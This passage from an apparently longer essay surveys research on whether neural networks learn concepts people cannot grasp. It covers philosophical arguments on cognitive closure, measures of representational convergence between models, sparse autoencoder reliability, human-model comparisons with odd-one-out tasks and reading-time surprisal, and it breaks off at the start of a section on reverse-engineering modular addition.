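Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. Every distinction between states therefore has a description, but for most of them even the shortest description is very long. For example, ten numbers that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states. A list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state, can describe any of these sets. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one set in 16 million has a description that short.

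Almost all of these sets are arbitrary, and nobody would have any reason to use them. The same calculation applies to a row of ten light switches. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their argument is only about possible distinctions, and that experiments must show which ones trained models use. They make the same point about a state halfway between a network's activity for "love" and its activity for one of Gödel's theorems. The halfway point exists, because it is an average of two lists of numbers, but it is interesting only if it systematically affects what the model does.

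Any distinction that a real network can use has a finite description. If the network's later layers respond to a distinction, the parameters in those layers and the rules for combining them are a finite description of it. The infinite version of the argument therefore doesn't apply to the concepts of real models. The finite version raises the more useful question of whether the shortest description of a model's concept is short enough for a person to use.

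### Closed questions and universal explainers

Philosophers debated the limits of human understanding long before anyone could look inside a large neural network. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people can make progress on, from mysteries, which may be beyond their abilities. He argued that people can learn so much from limited experience only because their minds have a specific inborn structure, and that this structure must also put some things out of reach. He has compared this limit to that of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction.

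In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn suggests that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but that people are "cognitively closed" to it, meaning that their ways of forming concepts can't reach it. He argues that people can learn about consciousness only through introspection and about the brain only through observation. He adds that theorising about what they observe in the brain won't give them the missing concept, because it will only lead to more concepts of the same physical kind. This last step is doubtful, since scientists have often invented concepts that are very different from anything they can see, such as the field in physics.

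Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) questioned whether the idea of completely untranslatable concepts makes sense. He argued that if we could translate none of a creature's sounds, we could not recognise them as language and would have no reason to think they expressed concepts. If we could translate most of them, we could explain the remaining differences equally well as disagreements about the facts or as differences in concepts.

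Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could not understand some truths that ordinary adults understand, and those truths would remain true even if there were no adults. Nagel thought we could be in the same position relative to some other creatures.

Researchers studying a network also have evidence unavailable to Davidson's translator. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can locate a pattern and measure the effects of changing it without knowing what it means. A follower of Davidson might answer that many things have reliable effects without expressing concepts. But someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour still needs to understand the distinctions it relies on, whether or not they count as concepts.

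Human languages typically pick out things and describe what they are like. Matti Eklund's *Alien Structure* (2024) asks whether a language could have a completely different structure, and whether it might represent reality better than ours. If a model's representations had such a structure, people couldn't understand them just by adding new words to English, because the words would not combine in the right way. This is very speculative, but if true, it would be a problem for methods that try to explain a network one feature at a time.

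The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to Chomsky and McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He compares this to the way any general-purpose computer can run the same programs as any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch therefore thinks another intelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory, and that people can make up the difference with machines.

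In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that anyone could be confident that humans can understand everything significant. He imagines people trying to help ants that could never understand an explanation of infectious disease. Deutsch could reply that ants differ from people because they don't create explanations at all. Conitzer's other example is quantum physics, which people still don't understand well intuitively a century after its development.

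Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes being able to represent a truth from finding it intuitive, which gives a reason not to count quantum physics as closed to us. Physicists can write down the equations of quantum physics, predict new experiments and design devices that depend on it, even if the theory never feels natural to them. The same abilities would show that a person had grasped a model's concept, so a concept could be within human reach even if it still felt strange after years of study.

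### Following a computation with a notebook

Deutsch's argument relies heavily on people's use of tools. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every step of a network's computation by hand, so she might seem able to understand any concept the network has.

Suppose a network outputs yes or no depending on 40 inputs, each either on or off. There are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A table with the answer for each combination would describe the network's behaviour completely, but reading it at one entry a second would take about 35,000 years.

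If the table were sorted, she could find the answer for one case in a minute or so without reading the rest. But she would learn nothing about the other entries. She could reproduce any of the network's decisions this way without knowing what the cases had in common, and she couldn't classify a new case without the table. Following a computation is therefore not enough to grasp a concept.

The table might have a simple explanation. If the network outputs yes whenever more than half of the inputs are on, a person could learn the rule in a few seconds and would no longer need the table. Most possible tables have no short rule, for the same reason that most sets of states have no short description. But a trained network's table is not random. Training usually covers only a tiny fraction of the trillion cases, so if the network does well on the rest, it must have learned some regularity in them.

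The rule need not be longer than the list of the network's own adjustable values. Reading a billion values at one per second would take about 32 years. That is much less than 35,000 years, but a list that long is still useless as an explanation. A computer could search for a shorter rule, but it may not find one, and even the shortest rule may combine too many variables for a person to understand without years of practice.

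## Comparing models with one another

If the world strongly favours some concepts over others, networks that different teams train on different data should end up with similar representations. Researchers can check this without understanding any of the networks, because they only need to record and compare their activity.

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and looking at which ones each network represents as similar. If one network's activity for a spaniel is close to its activity for a terrier and far from its activity for a lorry, they can check whether the same is true of the other network. They can't directly compare the lists of numbers that make up this activity, because the fifth number in one list has no connection with the fifth in the other, and one list may be much longer. Two networks could also encode exactly the same things along different directions,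 just as two maps of a town can have different sides at the top but still show the same streets close together.

### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment compares all the pairs of inputs at once. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average activity from each input's activity, then tabulates the similarity of every pair of inputs. The score measures how well the two networks' tables match, much as a correlation does. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 1 if the tables are identical apart from an overall scale. With 1,024 inputs, each table has about a million entries, most of them for pairs of unrelated things.

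Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of those pairs. For each input i, the researcher lists the k inputs closest to it in network A, N_A(i), and the k closest to it in network B, N_B(i). The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, averaged over all n inputs:

score = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the lists share three inputs on average, the score is 0.3. The score depends only on which inputs are in the lists, so two networks can get a perfect score even if they differ in how close the neighbours are.

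### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and captions are both shadows of the same world.

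Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks, using neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 standard tasks were also more similar to one another. To compare image networks with language models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the image networks and the captions to the language models. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the image networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this showed poor similarity or strong similarity obscured by noise.

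Some experiments join parts of separately trained networks. In one, researchers connected an image network to a language model through a single linear layer, and the combination could write captions and answer questions about pictures. This result is more direct evidence than a similarity score, because the language model could use what the image network encoded.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer options. If there is a best representation, large networks can get close to it, while small ones may each miss it in a different way. Training also favours simple solutions, which would discourage large networks from using needlessly complicated ones.

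"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events, in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Certain networks learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity such a network gives two observations a and b would equal log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))], plus a constant. For example, if a and b each occur in one scene out of 100, chance alone would put them together in one out of 10,000. If they actually occur together in one out of 1,000, the ratio is 10. The ratio is the same for pictures and descriptions of the same events, so networks trained on either would have the same similarities.

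Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some ideas that are easy to write down, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the networks can agree, and they found higher scores with more detailed captions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align with one another but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality. It argues that the events in Huh and colleagues' argument are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them.

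### Scores that unrelated networks would get

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how high two networks would score if they had nothing in common. For centred kernel alignment, that score depends on the networks' width, which is how many numbers each list contains.

Suppose two networks give every input a random list of numbers. Long random lists are almost at right angles to one another, so both similarity tables have large entries where an input is compared with itself and small entries everywhere else. The tables therefore match well by chance. For purely random numbers, the expected score is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks would score about 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. When the width is small compared with the number of inputs, the expected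 score is close to d/n, the rate Gröger and colleagues derive. Larger networks are usually wider, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations do not become more similar.

Comparing deeper networks also makes a misleadingly high score more likely. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every pair and report the best score. A language model with 32 layers and an image network with 24 have 768 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 in 100 chance of a misleadingly high score, at least one would almost certainly have one. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores aren't independent.

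Gröger and colleagues measure both effects by keeping the pictures in order and reassigning the captions at random, so that any remaining similarity is a coincidence. They repeat the calculation hundreds of times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find a threshold t that only about 5 per cent of the scores from shuffled captions exceed. The corrected version of a raw score s is (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17, and a perfect score is still 1.

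Neighbour overlap needs much less correction. If two networks are unrelated, each input on one network's list of k neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other's list, where n is the number of inputs in the collection. This is also the expected score. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, whatever the networks' width. Unrelated networks would therefore share about one neighbour for every ten inputs, whereas networks with the best score that Huh and colleagues found, 0.16, share 16. That score is low but far above chance, even if the search for the best layers raised it slightly.

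Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of pictures and captions using 204 pairs of models. With the standard form of centred kernel alignment, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image networks from 0.86 to 0.45. With a version that already adjusts for some of the bias, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. With neighbour overlap, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

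All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but little evidence remained that the overall arrangement of inputs becomes more similar as models improve. Huh and colleagues had not relied on that evidence much, since their own early tests with centred kernel alignment found only a very weak trend. Their main result, which used neighbour overlap, held.

Another test covered only very close inputs and took account of the exact distances between them. For most pairs of models, agreement was no better than chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but not vice versa.

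### How fine the agreement is

The ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items are the closest 1 per cent, but they may not be very similar to the original item. In a collection this small, the closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other car. In a collection of millions, an image network can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car, and both matches are reasonable.

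*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks still appear similar when they are compared on a larger collection of items. When the comparison used each item's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks that handled the same kind of data stayed about as similar. The overlap between pictures and text also remained stable when the neighbour lists always contained the nearest 1 per cent of the collection.

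Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They think the local agreement that survived the shuffling test is agreement about these broad categories. If they are right, the shared neighbourhoods show that both kinds of network separate cars from frogs, as people do. Unfamiliar concepts seem more likely to be found in the finer distinctions, where the two kinds of network mostly disagree.

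Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, better ones no longer agreed more with image networks. Poor captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models. On the Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with an image network was 0.46. The correlation was 0.66 on long, careful descriptions that people wrote for a different set of pictures, and still 0.59 after a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematical problems had no significant correlation with agreement.

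With good captions, the overlap exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks that handle the same kind of data. So even two image networks, or two language models, differ on roughly half of each input's neighbours. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between pictures and text, although the language models' lists contained 1,536 to 5,120 numbers. They suggest that much of the rest is noise or specific to one kind of data. The rest might also include concepts that only one of the networks has, but the scores can't show whether it does.

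### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers could learn more by comparing networks feature by feature, but they would need a reliable list of each network's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder produces the same list each time it is trained. They trained several on the activity of one network, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which determines each autoencoder's starting values.

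Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one dictionary with its own partner in another, choosing the pairs to make the average similarity as high as possible. An autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature and another to write it back into the activity. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by either direction gave the same partner and both directions were within about 45 degrees of that partner's. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so 45 degrees is much closer than would be expected by chance.

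Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the smaller model, and about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features were easy to understand. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner was active on short runs of letters inside longer words. On average, however, shared features were easier to explain. The fraction of features shared also depends on the method. It fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used an older type of autoencoder and smaller dictionaries, found that more than 90 per cent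 of features were shared.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. A strange entry in a single dictionary is therefore weak evidence for an alien concept, since a dictionary trained with a different seed might have divided the same activity into more familiar pieces. Researchers should at least check whether the entry appears with other seeds. A feature's absence from a dictionary is also weak evidence that the network lacks it, because the information could be spread over several other entries.

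### Models of molecules and materials

Networks trained on photographs and text may learn similar representations only because their data share a human point of view. Models of molecules and materials are a better test in this respect, because many learn from simulated forces and energies. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, including some trained on proteins and a few ordinary language models.

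Some of the models read a molecule as a string of characters and others use the positions of its atoms in space, but their representations were fairly similar. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate a model was, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate one. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

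Some of their other results suggest instead that the similarity may come from shared training data. On materials like those in the training data, two models with different designs trained on the same data were more alike than two with the same design trained on different data. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) likewise found that a model's original training still strongly influenced its representations after further training on new data.

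On large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models represented almost the same information but made poor predictions. Edamadaka and colleagues think the representations had all lost chemical information that the task required. Models can therefore have similar representations because they are all missing the same information.

MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were not very similar to those of other accurate models. It did much worse than one of those models on a more varied set of molecules, so Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only within a narrow range. Huh and colleagues also expected that specialised systems might not converge, because a shortcut can be very effective for a single task. A specialised system that outperforms people may therefore be a better place than a general one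 to look for unfamiliar concepts.

Researchers still disagree about whether models of matter converge. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Li and Walsh found almost no neighbour overlap between the Orb-v3 family of models and a group that includes MACE, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues had found strong similarity between MACE and some Orb-v3 models. The paper also points out that Edamadaka and colleagues did not correct their scores by shuffling, and that a correction can reverse a trend. Until someone repeats their comparison with corrected scores, it is only weak evidence of convergence.

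### Concepts that models share and people lack

Shared training data is an even more serious problem for language models, because most of them learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make models reason like humans and use similar hardware. Shuffling the inputs can't correct for any of these influences, because it only tests whether two networks are more similar than chance would predict, not what made them similar.

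Even networks with no data in common could converge on a concept that people lack. Suppose two protein models group proteins by some property of their folding that no biologist has noticed. Their lists of neighbours would match, and their similarity score would rise. The agreement would be good reason to think the property was real, but it wouldn't make the property easier for a person to learn. The pressures that Huh and colleagues describe might even lead large networks to the same concept that people can't learn, since a representation can be simple for a network and very complicated for a person.

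An average score can also hide a rare concept. Suppose two networks agree perfectly except on about 1 per cent of inputs, for which one network uses an unfamiliar concept and has completely different neighbours. Those inputs' own neighbour lists account for 1 per cent of the score, and they also fill about 1 per cent of the places on the other lists, so the score would fall only from 1 to about 0.98. Real scores are so much lower that nobody would notice the difference.

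A low score doesn't show that either network has an unfamiliar concept. *Separability Is Not Alignability* (2026) makes a related point about matching molecules with their spectra, the patterns that instruments record from them. A model of spectra may distinguish every molecule and still arrange them quite differently from a model of molecular structure. Similarly, two natural latents for the same parts of the world determine each other, but two networks that encode them could still give the same input different neighbours.

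The scores also depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to philosophers' disjunction problem, in which a representation's correlations with things in the world may not settle which of them it is about. One network might have a feature for deadlines, and another a feature for any choice that will soon close, such as when to smooth wet concrete. If every such choice in the test passages involved a deadline, the two features would match perfectly.

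## Comparing models with people

Networks can share a concept that people lack, so researchers also need to compare networks with people. Nobody can record a person's concepts as a list of numbers, although brain scans give a rough picture of them. In most comparisons, researchers therefore give people and models the same task and look for differences in their answers.

### The odd-one-out task

A participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. In an example from the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, the objects are a guitar, an elephant and a chair. A participant who picks the elephant has judged the guitar and the chair to be the most similar pair.

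The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. According to *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might group a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine. Researchers therefore count two objects as similar if people group them together across many different third objects.

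The usual collection of objects, called THINGS, contains 1,854 of them, which can form about 1.06 billion different threes. About 12,000 people gave 4.7 million usable answers, enough for less than half of 1 per cent of the possible questions. To fill the gaps, researchers fit a statistical model that gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension. None of the numbers is negative and most are close to zero. The similarity s of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their numbers. The predicted probability that people will keep objects i and j together and reject k is

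P = e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

For example, suppose the only dimension that matters is how wooden an object is, and the guitar scores 1, the chair 1.5 and the elephant 0. The guitar and chair then have a similarity of 1.5, and the other two pairs have 0. The formula predicts that 69 per cent of people will reject the elephant and about 15 per cent will reject each of the others. A computer adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's real answers as well as possible. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so researchers look at the objects that score highest on each one and give it a label, such as "animal-related" or "round".

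People often disagree about the answer. From 25 answers to each of 1,000 questions, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) estimates that even the best possible predictor would be right only about 67 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

### Asking language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to two models that are now several generations old. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs of them. They kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier research had found 66 for people.

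A model's dimension counted as strongly related to a human one if their correlation was above 0.4. By that standard, 31 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart. With a threshold of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions.

Most of the dimensions without a counterpart were not very strange. ChatGPT separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks, while people's answers reflected broader groups such as food. People had dimensions for red, white and black, which the models lacked. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Learning from text alone seems to leave out some of what people know through their senses and movements.

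Six of ChatGPT's dimensions and nine of Gemini's were hard to label, but so were four of the dimensions from people's own answers. The method can evidently produce obscure dimensions from human answers alone, so a model's dimension may be hard to label without representing an alien concept.

Another problem is that a model trained on human writing may answer as a person would, even if it represents the objects differently. Du and colleagues checked this with two open models, whose internal activity they could record. For Qwen2-VL, which handles both pictures and text, the similarities between objects in its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, but those in its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. The two sets correlated at 0.38 with each other. So a model's answers can make its representations look more human than they are. For the text model Llama 3.1, however, the answers and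 the activity both correlated at about 0.5 with people's similarities.

How closely a model matches people also depends on the task used to compare them. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), similarities between objects derived from GPT-3's odd-one-out answers accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in similarities derived from people's answers to the same questions, but 69 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of pairs of objects. Another model, Flan-XXL, failed to separate living from non-living things when it rated pairs.

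Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. When they compared patterns of similarity, Gemini's dimensions matched the brain about 85 per cent as well as the human dimensions did, and ChatGPT's about 60 per cent as well. When they used the dimensions to predict activity at each small point in the brain, ChatGPT's did 90 per cent as well as the human dimensions and Gemini's nearly matched them. Such percentages therefore mean little unless the measure is stated.

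### Dimensions inside image networks

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated a network's choices from its internal activity, which avoided the problem with spoken or written answers. For any three photographs, they found the two that produced the most similar activity and counted the third as the odd one out. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million choices by VGG-16, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. The same method gave 68 dimensions when applied to people's choices.

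The overall correlation between the network's similarities and people's was 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, and the correlations for the other pairs declined gradually. Raters sorted the dimensions into kinds without knowing which came from people. They judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or what people know about it, and only a few to mix meaning with appearance. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed, such as one for things that are both green and organic. The raters could not classify about 7 per cent of the human dimensions and 9 per cent of the network's.

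That difference is small, but Mahner and colleagues calculated that the dimensions raters could not interpret carried 8 per cent of the total weight in the network, against 4 per cent in people. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people do, though the bias was smaller in one of them, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

Even the dimensions that looked human differed from the human ones. One seemed to be about animals and passed several standard tests. Heat maps showed that it responded to the relevant parts of photographs, and images generated to activate it fitted the label. But when Mahner and colleagues compared it directly with the human dimension, they found it was very weak for some photographs of animals and strong for cages and mesh. Perhaps the network had learned that cages and animals tend to appear together. People can easily understand such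 a concept, but someone who relied on the label "animal-related" would make wrong predictions about the dimension.

A much larger comparison found more dimensions that people could not interpret. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) derived 50 dimensions from each of 162 image networks and measured how consistently each reappeared in the other networks. They then asked people recruited online to label about 1,000 representative dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. People labelled 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions "neither", compared with 4 per cent of the most shared.

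When image networks agree about everyday objects, they mostly agree on concepts that people also have. This is some evidence against networks converging on concepts that people lack, at least for this kind of material. The dimensions that networks shared most also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the rest did, with 42 per cent accuracy against 37, and better predicted recordings from the part of a macaque's brain that helps it recognise objects. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* similarly compared human brain scans with more than 200,000 network dimensions.

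On average, removing an unshared dimension damaged the description of a network's similarities about as much as removing a widely shared one. If the unshared dimensions are real concepts, networks rely on many distinctions that people don't readily recognise. But they could also be mixtures of several ordinary features, because the method can't separate features that a network has packed together. The raters only looked at examples and weren't taught the dimensions, so a label of "neither" doesn't show that a dimension is hard to learn.

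### Objects that already have names

THINGS includes only concrete objects with common English names, chosen because they are easy to identify in a photograph. This makes the comparison fair to human participants but poorly suited to finding unfamiliar concepts. For example, a choice between a guitar, an elephant and a chair would never depend on a chess program's representation of a promising position or a language model's feature for options that will soon be unavailable.

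The statistical model also leaves out dimensions that do little to improve its predictions, so a concept that matters for only a few objects, or only in unusual sets of three, may never appear. As with scores that compare two networks, the correlation with people's answers could be very high even when one side has a concept that the other lacks.

### Categories and typical members

People's categories have more structure than a list of members. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent this structure, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the items by how more than 40 models represent the words, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models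 scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, a model with 340 million adjustable values, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer. A model might still store or work out typicality in another way, so these results don't show that it would call a penguin a typical bird if asked.

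Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their categories more aggressively than people do. They give each set of categories a score with two parts, and a lower score is better. The first part is the number of bits of information that an item's category provides about which item it is. If 16 items form four equal categories, identifying an item takes 4 bits, and its category provides 2 of them. The second part is the spread within categories, measured as the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. Larger categories reduce the number of bits but usually increase the spread.

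The groups derived from every model scored better than the human categories. But Shani and colleagues formed those groups with k-means, a procedure that searches for the groups with the least spread. Nobody chose the human categories that way, so the models' groups had an advantage. The result on typicality is better evidence of a difference between models and people, because it doesn't depend on k-means.

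### Retraining networks to judge similarity as people do

If networks differ from people because they lack human concepts, making them more human-like should require teaching them a lot. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to make image networks more human-like in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of them work, illustrates the problem with a network that can identify hundreds of car models but may still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mainly of metal.

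Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's odd-one-out answers to learn a simple transformation that could stretch, rotate and shift a large network's representation. The transformed network agreed with people's choices 61.7 per cent of the time, close to the limit of about 67 per cent. The researchers then used it to pick the odd one out in a very large number of new sets of three images, and trained other networks to match its choices.

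The networks answered new questions at three levels, before and after retraining, and an answer counted as right if it matched the most common human answer. On questions about broad differences, such as between animals and vehicles, the original networks were right 36 to 57 per cent of the time. After retraining, they all scored 66 to 69 per cent. People agreed with one another only 62 per cent of the time on these questions, so the retrained networks matched the most common answer more often than people matched each other. Retraining helped less with fine distinctions within a category. On questions about the boundaries between categories, many of the original networks already did about as well as people.

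After retraining, the networks' uncertainty also tended to be higher on the broad questions that people took longer to answer. The correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

The teacher's transformation is too simple to add a distinction that the original activity doesn't contain, so the large network must already have encoded much of what it needed to match human judgments, but given it too little weight. For instance, one of the original networks represented lizards as similar to some plants because of colour, texture or background, and retraining moved the lizards closer to other animals. A low similarity score can therefore reflect the wrong emphasis rather than a missing human concept.

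The retrained networks also did better than before in 32 of 40 comparisons where they had to recognise new categories from a single example each. They made fewer mistakes on photographs that often mislead networks but not people. The human arrangement seems to help with these tasks, though people designed the tasks around their own categories. These results do not show that retraining removed the unfamiliar distinctions, because a network could rearrange its representation of everyday objects and still use those distinctions elsewhere.

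### Whether more capable models become less like people

For years, image networks that recognised objects more accurately also matched the vision of people and other primates more closely. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that on three benchmarks, the match stopped improving and in some cases got worse as networks approached or exceeded human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that primates don't use.

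Other results suggest that capability alone doesn't make models more humanlike. Among the 162 networks that Mahner and colleagues compared, neither size nor accuracy predicted how many widely shared dimensions a network had, even though networks with more of these dimensions matched people better. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more general model than the image networks, matched people at best slightly better than the stronger image networks did before retraining. But their retrained networks became both more humanlike and more accurate, so higher accuracy doesn't have to make networks less like people.

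The choice of layer can affect such trends. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that an older type of image network always matched people best at its final layer, while some newer ones matched people best at a middle layer. A researcher who compared only final layers might think these newer networks had become less human-like, when the human-like representation had only moved to an earlier layer.

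Language models show a clearer rise and fall. Researchers test them by measuring how long people spend on each word of a text, then checking how well the model's surprisal at each word predicts that time, after allowing for factors such as the word's length and how common it is. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the word in advance, so a word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes a version of this method.

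At first, better language models predicted reading times better, according to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). But in 2022, researchers found that larger models in the GPT-2 family made worse predictions, and later studies found the same with more models. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the result to brain scans.

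The main explanation for why large models predict human reading times less well than small ones is that they are too good at predicting rare words. Suppose a small model gives a common word a surprisal of 2 bits and a rare one 10 bits, while a large model gives them 2 and 5. The large model then underestimates how much longer people spend on the rare word. If it had halved both numbers, its predictions would have been just as good as the small model's, because the researchers could have assumed twice as much reading time per bit.

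Models also underestimate how much people slow down when a sentence misleads them, as at the last word of "The horse raced past the barn fell". The models that best fit ordinary reading are those whose predictions resemble counts of how often words follow one another. As models get better at predicting text, adding such counts to their surprisal improves the fit to reading times more.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (October 2026) reviews several explanations for the decline in surprisal's predictive power. The decline also occurs when researchers remove the test passages from the training data, so large models aren't just remembering the texts. But the trend may differ between kinds of text, and most of the evidence comes from a few collections.

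The rise and fall resembles the second half of Olah's curve, in which models are easiest to interpret at around human level and then become harder. But how well a model predicts reading times shows how closely it resembles an average reader, not how easy it is to understand. A large model may predict a rare medical term because it knows more medicine than most readers, and a doctor might predict it too. The model may also rely on associations too complicated for anyone to use while reading. Testing specialists on texts from their own field could help separate these explanations. If large models predicted specialists' reading times better than other people's, at least part of the decline would come from knowledge that people can learn.

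## Reverse-engineered networks and the methods found inside them

Comparing a model's answers with people's can show that the answers differ, but not how the model gets its answers or whether a person could follow its method. To find out, researchers reverse-engineer the network by working out from its parameters and activity how it turns inputs into outputs. The most complete results come from very small networks that learn a single arithmetic task.

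### Addition on five circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised these and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the others correctly, so it must have learned a general method.

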